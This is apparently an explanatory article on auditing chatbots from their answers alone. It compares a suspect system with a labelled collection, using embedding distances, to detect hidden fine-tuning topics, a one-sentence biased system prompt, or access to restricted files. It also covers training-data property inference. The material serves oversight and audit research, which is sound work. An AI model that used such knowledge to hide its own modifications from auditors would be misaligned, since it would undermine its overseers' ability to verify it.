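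This bounds the probability that the classifier does no better than chance. A small bound doesn't mean a small error rate, because a classifier that is right 51% of the time still beats chance. For embeddings that never give two different answers the same numbers, Helm and colleagues prove a stronger result, that the same expression bounds the probability of falling noticeably short of the best accuracy achievable from the systems' answers. Real sentence-embedding models don't strictly meet this condition, though the researchers argue that they come close in practice.

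Both results assume that the suspect comes from the same population as the labelled systems. An auditor who built her collection from a small Qwen model can't rely on this if the bank's chatbot runs on Claude. There is some encouraging evidence from the related problem of predicting benchmark scores. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, predicted each model's score after removing all its relatives from the collection. Using 16 of the 1,000 questions in a medical exam, their average error was 6.6 percentage points, compared with 8.7 from marking the 16 answers alone. But one hidden instruction probably affects far fewer answers than general medical knowledge does, so it could be much harder to distinguish from the differences between model families.

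### Why more questions cannot replace labelled systems

Asking more questions locates each system more precisely but doesn't add labelled systems to the collection. If the promoter differs from the neutral chatbot in both tone and recommendations, an auditor who asks 1,000 questions can measure both differences precisely and still not know which one goes with the label. Adding a friendly but neutral chatbot to the collection would help her more.

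Helm and colleagues show an extreme version in a simulation. Each simulated system has r features that are either on or off, and its label depends on whether the number of features that are on is odd or even. A system that matches the suspect in all but one feature therefore has the opposite label. With ten features there are 1,024 combinations, and 100 labelled systems cover fewer than a tenth of them. The classifier did no better than chance in about half of the runs, however many questions it used. With five features there are only 32 combinations, and 100 systems were enough for the failure rate to fall sharply as the number of questions rose. When the researchers varied the number of labelled systems, the failure rate levelled off at a different value for each collection size, and extra questions did not reduce it further.

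How fast γ(n) shrinks depends on how the two classes are arranged. If both form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, the extra error from a limited sample is roughly proportional to the number of coordinates divided by n, so doubling the collection roughly halves it. No such rate holds in general, because for any classifier and any fixed number of labelled systems, some arrangement of the classes keeps that classifier's accuracy close to chance.

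### Estimating the rank and finding informative questions

To use the bound, the auditor needs r and ρ, which she estimates from a trial run on her labelled systems. She arranges the distances in a query-model matrix, E, with a row for each question and a column for each pair of systems.

Suppose the distances between three labelled chatbots are 0.98, 0.50 and 0.08 on one question, half of those on another, and zero on a third. The three rows of distances are multiples of a single pattern, so only one singular value is above zero and r is 1. The singular value decomposition also gives each question a loading proportional to its weight α. Here the loadings are 0.89, 0.45 and 0.

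In real data, noise makes all the singular values positive, so the auditor divides each value by the next and looks for the largest ratio. If the values are 12, 3, 2 and 1.5, the ratios are 4, 1.5 and 1.33, and she sets r to 1 because the first ratio is the largest. When r is greater than 1, she rotates the patterns so that, as far as possible, each question loads on only a few of them.

To estimate ρ, the auditor fits a mixture of two bell curves to the sizes of the loadings, one for questions with loadings near zero and one for the rest. Her estimate is the first curve's share of the mixture. She then draws her audit questions from the second group.

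A trial with 100 labelled systems and 200 questions requires 20,000 answers, all from systems the auditor controls. The suspect endpoint has to answer only the few questions she selects, so querying it costs little and the audit is hard to notice.

In simulations, the method always found the correct rank once it had about 20 questions. But the simulated distances contained no noise, so the singular values beyond the true rank were essentially zero and the largest ratio was easy to spot. The estimate was 1 in all three audits that Helm and colleagues ran on language models. This is weaker evidence for a single direction than it appears, because distances are never negative, and the shared positive average of a matrix of positive numbers usually produces one dominant singular value.

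The method also selects questions without using the labels, so the auditor doesn't have to know which subjects are relevant. But this favours questions that bring out whatever the systems differ on most. If half of the chatbots in her collection wrote long answers and half wrote short ones, the questions with the highest loadings might be those that bring out differences in length, even if length has nothing to do with the hidden property.

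Helm, Johnson and Priebe use the known benchmark scores of the reference models to select questions. They draw many random sets of questions, compute coordinates from each set, and keep the set whose coordinates best predict those scores. With sets of eight questions from a mathematics benchmark, the chosen set predicted the scores of new models with lower error than the average random set, though the advantage faded as the sets grew. An auditor could do the same with labels in place of scores. With few labelled systems and many candidate sets, however, some set will fit well by luck, so she should check her choice on systems she left out of the selection.

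### How many questions to ask

If the auditor accepts a failure probability of δ, she can allow half of it for unlucky questions and half for having too few labelled systems. Setting rρ^m equal to δ/2 and solving for m gives the number of questions:

m* = ⌈ln(δ/2r) / ln ρ⌉

The half brackets mean rounding up, and δ/2r means δ divided by 2r. With δ = 0.05 and r = 1, the numerator is ln 0.025, or −3.69. If ρ is 0.48, the denominator is −0.73 and the ratio is just over 5, so she needs six questions. Six questions are enough only if she also has enough labelled systems to bring γ(n) down to 0.025, and the formula doesn't give the number of systems required.

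The value of 0.48 comes from an audit of fine-tuning data. The same estimate gave 0.41 for an audit of system prompts and 0.69 for retrieval. The table shows the number of questions for each audit and the results when Helm and colleagues measured the distance between the same answers in other ways.

| Distance between two answers | Fine-tuning: ρ, questions | System prompts: ρ, questions | Retrieval: ρ, questions |
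|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean (main results) | 0.48, 6 | 0.41, 5 | 0.69, 10 |
| Euclidean (classical energy distance) | 0.36, 4 | 0.17, 3 | 0.49, 6 |
| Gaussian kernel | 0.39, 4 | 0.28, 3 | 0.37, 4 |

The Gaussian kernel levels off for answers that are already far apart. The estimates also changed with the embedding model. For system prompts, ρ ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across four embedding models, which corresponds to between four and seven questions.

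If the supposedly uninformative questions had no weight, the choice of distance wouldn't matter, because two identical embeddings are at distance zero by all three measures. The estimates vary because most questions carry a little information, and the cutoff between "little" and "none" depends on the measure. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that the zero set is an idealization and suggest replacing it with the probability that the total weight of the chosen questions is too low, but they haven't yet worked out that version.

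The rank has little effect on the number of questions needed. With ρ = 0.48, increasing the rank from one direction to ten raises the number of questions only from six to nine. The number of labelled systems required may rise far more, as it did in the simulation.

The pool of questions matters much more. In each of the three audits, the researchers had written or chosen half of the pool to probe the hidden property. If an auditor instead draws questions from general conversation, and only one in 100 bears on the property, ρ is 0.99 and the formula gives 368 questions. The small numbers in the table therefore depend on the auditor making a reasonable guess about which subjects to cover.

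### Systems that answered different questions

The method requires every system to answer the same questions, so the auditor can't simply add old transcripts to her collection. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, relax this requirement. They compare every answer from one system with every answer from the other, and give more weight to pairs of answers whose questions are similar:

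A(f, f′) = Σ_j Σ_l w(q_j, q_l) s(x_j, x′_l) / Σ_j Σ_l w(q_j, q_l)

Here w is the similarity of two questions and s is the similarity of the two answers. If one chatbot answered "Which savings account should I open?" and another answered "Where should I put my savings?", the comparison of their answers counts almost as much as if the questions had been identical. The squared distance is then A(f, f) + A(f′, f′) − 2A(f, f′), and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

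Helm and colleagues tested this only on predicting benchmark scores. Across 93 models and 18 tasks, with one question per task, their method's average error was 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.171 for the method that uses only shared questions. With eight questions per task, the errors were almost the same (0.109 and 0.111). The theoretical error bound quadruples if the average similarity between questions halves, so transcripts about mortgages would probably add little to an audit of savings advice.

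## Classifying a system against a labelled collection: three experiments

Helm and colleagues tried the method on three audits, one each for fine-tuning, system prompts and retrieval. For each audit they built 100 or 120 systems, gave half of them a hidden property, and asked all of them the same 200 questions, half of which concerned the property. They then trained a random forest on the coordinates of the labelled systems and used it to label the rest, where guessing would be right half the time.

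### Adapters trained on political questions

The first audit tests whether a model's fine-tuning data included questions about politics. The researchers trained 100 rank-8 LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They trained each adapter on 500 examples, drawn from questions and answers on the website Yahoo! Answers. For fifty adapters, the examples covered only science, health, education, computers and sports. Across the other fifty, the share of political questions rose in even steps from 10% to 100%.

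Training ran for three epochs, or about 190 updates, at a learning rate of 0.0001, which is 100 times the rate in the TinyChange benchmark. TinyChange's adapters barely moved the weights, so these fine-tunes should leave a much clearer trace in the text.

The relevant questions came from the website's politics category, which also supplied the training data. One was "Who's the President of your country?" The unrelated questions came from a trivia collection, and the researchers removed any that contained words such as "senator", "hospital" or "software". They paired each political question with a trivia question at least as long, in case length affected the answers.

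### One sentence in a system prompt

In the second audit, the hidden property is a single sentence. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 100 system prompts of four sentences each, on the chatbot's field, its audience and its values, plus a general closing remark. In 50 prompts, the values sentence tells the model to prefer and recommend natural, time-tested approaches over newer ones. In the other 50, it tells the model to present options on their merits. The ten fields include healthcare, personal finance and gardening. Each appears five times in each half, so the field alone doesn't reveal the label.

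The relevant questions, such as "What should I consider when choosing a multivitamin?", ask for recommendations without hinting at the bias. The researchers excluded questions that contained words such as "natural", "organic" or "traditional". The unrelated questions, such as one asking for the square root of 144, each have one correct answer.

### Chatbots with access to restricted files

The third audit uses 120 customer-service chatbots for Meridian Technologies, a company the researchers invented so that no model could know about it from training. All the chatbots search a public store of 400 passages, and 60 search only that store. Of the rest, 20 also search an internal finance store, 20 an internal human resources (HR) store, and 20 both. These two restricted stores each hold 250 passages, on subjects such as takeover targets, board meetings, salary bands and disciplinary records.

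Each chatbot can search only a random 70% to 80% of each store it has access to, and it receives the five passages closest to the question. The public store includes published accounts and job advertisements so that a chatbot without restricted access can still retrieve something about money and staff. Fifty of the relevant questions are about finance and 50 are about HR. The 100 unrelated questions are about public matters, such as what the company's main product does.

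### Accuracy and the choice of questions

The table shows how often the random forest was right when Helm and colleagues used only the relevant questions.

| Hidden property | 1 question | 10 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political training data | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Preference for natural options | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Access to restricted files | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The system prompt row comes from Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral. The revised paper's main system prompt results come from a different model, Mistral Small, so this row doesn't describe quite the same systems as the paper's charts.

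Small differences in the table mean little. The researchers averaged over hundreds of random divisions into labelled and tested systems, but every division reused the same 100 or 120 systems. An accuracy of 0.80 measured on 100 systems has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

Even with 100 questions, the fine-tuning classifier misclassified one adapter in eight. Some political adapters may have been trained on too little political material to stand out, since it made up less than 20% of the data for six of the 50. The correlation in the group's 2024 experiment also supports this explanation.

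An auditor may not know which questions are relevant, so the researchers also selected questions automatically, choosing those that brought out the largest differences among the systems. At every number of questions, the selected questions did at least as well as random draws from the full pool, which in turn did at least as well as the rejected questions. The gap was widest for retrieval, where ten selected questions brought the error close to zero, while about 20 rejected ones left it above 10%. Questions the researchers had labelled relevant by hand did better than the automatically selected ones in all three audits.

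The automatic sorting agreed only loosely with the researchers' own. On the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, it scored between 0.15 and 0.18. With two groups of equal size, that corresponds to putting roughly 70% of the questions in the intended group, compared with 50% by chance.

Some of these disagreements may not be mistakes. The classifiers did better than chance in every audit even when they used only questions labelled unrelated by hand, so those questions must carry some signal. Helm and colleagues suggest that a question about sport might reveal political training data because politicians pass laws on sports betting.

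### Why retrieval was easiest

The formula for the number of questions needed gives ten for retrieval, six for fine-tuning and five for system prompts, but retrieval was by far the easiest of the three in practice. The formula depends on ρ, the share of questions with no signal, and treats all the others alike, however strong their signal.

In the retrieval audit, few questions distinguish the systems, but those few do so very clearly. A chatbot with the HR files can give internal details about salary bands, while one without them has to use public information or say that it doesn't know. By contrast, two Qwen adapters asked about a president will probably both give ordinary answers that differ slightly in content or tone.

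The accuracy of 0.83 from one question is about what one would expect if a single question almost settles whether a chatbot has access to the kind of file it concerns. A finance question can't expose a chatbot that has only the HR files. If it perfectly exposed the 40 chatbots with finance files, the best classifier would be right about those 40 and the 60 with only public files, and wrong about the 20 with only HR files, giving an accuracy of 100/120, or 83%. The same holds for an HR question. Ten random relevant questions nearly always include both finance and HR questions, which would explain the rise to 0.99.

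The formula can rank two audits in the wrong order, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that in audit A, 30% of questions are informative, and each of these alone gives the right label 95% of the time. In audit B, 60% are informative, but each alone gives the right label only 60% of the time. In each audit, the auditor asks five random questions and takes a majority vote of the informative ones, guessing if there are none or the vote is tied.

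| | Audit A | Audit B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that no question is informative | 17% | 1% |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 63% |

The formula looks only at the first row and prefers B.

It does give a reasonable idea of how quickly adding questions reduces failures. In all three real audits, failures declined with the number of questions at about the rate predicted from the estimated ρ, though they started at a lower level than the bound allows.

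### What the classifiers may have learned

Helm and colleagues write that an auditor with a labelled collection can infer any property with better-than-chance accuracy, even if one model alone would never reveal it. Their theorem requires that some questions in the pool reveal the property and that the embeddings preserve the resulting differences.

The experiments also don't test whether a system was modified at all. Both groups of Qwen adapters are fine-tuned, so the classifier detects a topic in the training data, not fine-tuning itself. If the auditor gave it the original Qwen model, it would still label the model "political" or "not political". Every chatbot in the second audit has a system prompt about its values, and every one in the third has a document store. The auditor could add a class of unmodified systems, but at temperature zero, copies of one unmodified model would give essentially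 the same answers, so they would amount to a single data point. To show the classifier normal variation, she would have to vary something harmless, such as the wording of an ordinary system prompt.

The classifier might have picked up how people write in political discussions rather than the topic itself. In their 2024 paper, Helm and colleagues point out that political and non-political training texts use words with different frequencies, which affects a model's answers on other subjects too. One check would be to test adapters trained on a different extra topic, such as religion. If the classifier labelled them political, it would be reacting to something other than politics.

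GPT-4o-mini wrote the personas in the system prompts separately for the two classes, so the three sentences besides the values sentence may also differ systematically. For example, a persona built around a sentence on natural approaches might mention wholesome food more often, which the classifier could use. Such a leak could explain the better-than-chance results on factual questions, though the values sentence could also have affected those answers slightly. A cleaner design would use each of 50 personas twice, changing only the values sentence. Both versions of a persona should go into the same part of the split, so that the classifier can't learn to recognize the persona.

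The labelled and tested systems are also closely related. All the adapters share a base model and a training recipe, and the researchers drew the training examples from fixed pools of 2,500 documents to reduce irrelevant differences. Two adapters that each take 500 examples from the same pool have about 100 in common. With 40 labelled adapters drawing from that pool, the chance that none of them was trained on a given example is 0.8⁴⁰, or about one in 7,500. The classifier therefore learned from adapters that, together, had been trained on almost all the text used to train the tested adapter.

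In the retrieval audit, the labelled chatbots search samples of the same restricted files as the suspect. An auditor who has those files can already ask the suspect about details in a particular document. An auditor without them could invent similar files for the labelled systems. It seems plausible that the classifier would then learn to distinguish precise internal figures from vague answers, but the experiment didn't test this.

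Half of the systems in each collection had the hidden property, a proportion that will be rare outside a laboratory. Suppose one bank chatbot in ten was trained on customers' complaints, and a classifier is right 88% of the time both for those chatbots and for the rest. Among 1,000 chatbots, it would correctly flag 88 of the 100 trained on complaints and wrongly flag 108 of the other 900, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

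### Testing on datasets the classifier has never seen

A bank's complaints are almost certainly not in the auditor's collection, so a classifier is useful to her only if it works on fine-tunes trained on data outside that collection. Rane tested this in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (November 2026). The classifier had to identify which of five domains a fine-tune's training data came from: medicine, computer code, mathematics, non-English text or narrative prose. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

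Rane trained 36 LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-0.8B, two on each of 18 public datasets. Nearly all used 1.5 million tokens, about twice as many as any adapter in the politics experiment could have processed, even counting repeats. Every model generated text from the same neutral prompts, so the auditor could write them without guessing the subject of the fine-tuning.

To test each fine-tune, Rane removed both runs on its dataset and trained the classifier on the 34 runs from the other 17 datasets. The classifier could therefore recognize a medical fine-tune only by what that fine-tune shared with fine-tunes on other medical datasets. Using only the generated text, it classified 23 of the 36 runs correctly, an accuracy of 0.639.

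A pilot had shown why the precaution matters. Rane trained a classifier on one run from each dataset and tested it on the other, and accuracy was 100%. A control with shuffled labels then showed that the classifier was recognizing individual datasets. If a medical dataset is relabelled "code", a classifier that has memorized the dataset will still assign the false label to that dataset's second run, whereas one that has learned what medical fine-tunes have in common should make errors.

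The politics experiment may have the same problem, because its random splits put adapters trained on overlapping examples on both sides of each split. Its accuracy of 0.88 may partly reflect recognition of one pool of 2,500 political documents. The two scores aren't directly comparable, since one task has two classes and the other has five, but 0.639 is better evidence of performance on unfamiliar data.

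The figure is still imprecise. Two runs on the same dataset tend to be right or wrong together, so the 36 runs contain less information than 36 independent tests. To allow for this, Rane resampled whole datasets and obtained an interval from 0.417 to 0.861. Treating the runs as independent would have given a misleadingly narrow 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.80. The lower end of the wider interval is still about twice the chance level, so the method very probably detects something about the domain, but its error rate on new datasets could be anywhere from about one in seven to more than half.

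Accuracy remained stable when Rane added a third run per dataset with a fresh sample of that dataset's text, and changing the adapters' rank between 8 and 64 didn't affect the predictions from text. Adding token probabilities didn't help, so an auditor with black-box access is at no disadvantage here without them.

Access to the model's internals didn't help either. A classifier using activations reached 61%, and one using summary statistics of the weights reached 42%, which was indistinguishable from chance under the resampling. Before seeing any results, Rane had predicted that the weights would be the most informative and the text the least. The order was the reverse, but with so few datasets this is only suggestive, and richer measurements of the weights might do better.

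The study covers one small base model and had a cloud computing budget of $30. Its domains were deliberately chosen to be far apart, and Rane expects finer distinctions, such as between two medical specialties, to be harder. Distinguishing a chatbot trained on a bank's complaints from one trained on the same bank's ordinary customer enquiries is probably closer to that harder task.

### Where the labelled systems come from

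In each of these experiments, the researchers knew the base model because they had chosen it. An auditor who wants to build a similar collection for the bank's chatbot has to find out which model the chatbot uses and how the bank trained it.

*Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) covers a related task, which is to estimate what share of a model's fine-tuning data has some property, such as the share of patients in a set of medical conversations who are women. The method uses "shadow models", which are labelled imitations of the suspect. The tester picks several possible shares and fine-tunes several models at each one, so five shares with six models each would require 30 fine-tunes. She records how often certain keywords appear in each model's output, then trains another model, called a meta-classifier, to predict the share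 from those frequencies.

The imitations must closely match the suspect model. Huang and colleagues assume the tester knows the base model, the fine-tuning method, the instruction template and the number of training examples. She also needs data that differ from the suspect's only in how common the property is. They met that last condition by splitting one dataset, using 15,000 conversations for the target models and the remaining 14,791 for the imitations. An auditor of the bank might use complaints about other banks, but these would also differ in products, customers and style. She might narrow down the base model with the tests researchers use to catch resellers, although the bank's system prompt could interfere with them.

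Huang and colleagues also describe a method that needs no collection. The tester gives the model an opening that fits the suspected data, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", and lets it continue many times. She labels each continuation, discards the unclear ones, and calculates

estimated share = (continuations with the property) / (continuations she could label)

Suppose the auditor tries this on the bank's model with an opening about a bank account. Of 500 continuations, 300 are clear enough to label, and 90 of those are complaints, so she estimates that 30% of the training conversations were complaints. She should run the same test on the base model if she can, because it might also write complaints when given that opening.

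This simpler method worked very well when fine-tuning had taught the model to predict both sides of a conversation, or when the property was visible in both the patients' questions and the doctors' answers. The shadow models worked especially well when the training covered only the doctors' answers and the property appeared mainly in the questions. A customer-service chatbot probably resembles the second case, since a bank would usually train it only to write the replies. An ordinary chat endpoint may also refuse to write the customer's side.

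For some properties, the auditor can use existing models and label them by measuring the property herself. Helm and colleagues (2024) collected 58 models, many of them fine-tuned or merged versions of others. They scored each model's toxicity by having a separate model rate its answers to a standard set of prompts. With enough questions, the score of the model whose answers were closest to a new model's predicted the new model's toxicity better than the average score of the models it was directly derived from or that were directly derived from it. The results for bias were similar.

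This approach works because toxicity is visible in the answers. An auditor can't use prompts to reliably label whether a model was trained on complaints, since that is what she is trying to find out. She would have to rely on developers who disclose their training data, and they may differ in other ways from those who don't.

Building a collection takes a lot of work, but the auditor can reuse it. Helm and colleagues exclude the one-time work of querying and scoring the reference models from the time savings they report for toxicity, because comparing the models on toxicity requires that work anyway. A regulator who examined many chatbots built on the same model could use one collection for all of them, though she would probably need new labelled systems whenever the companies moved to a new base model.
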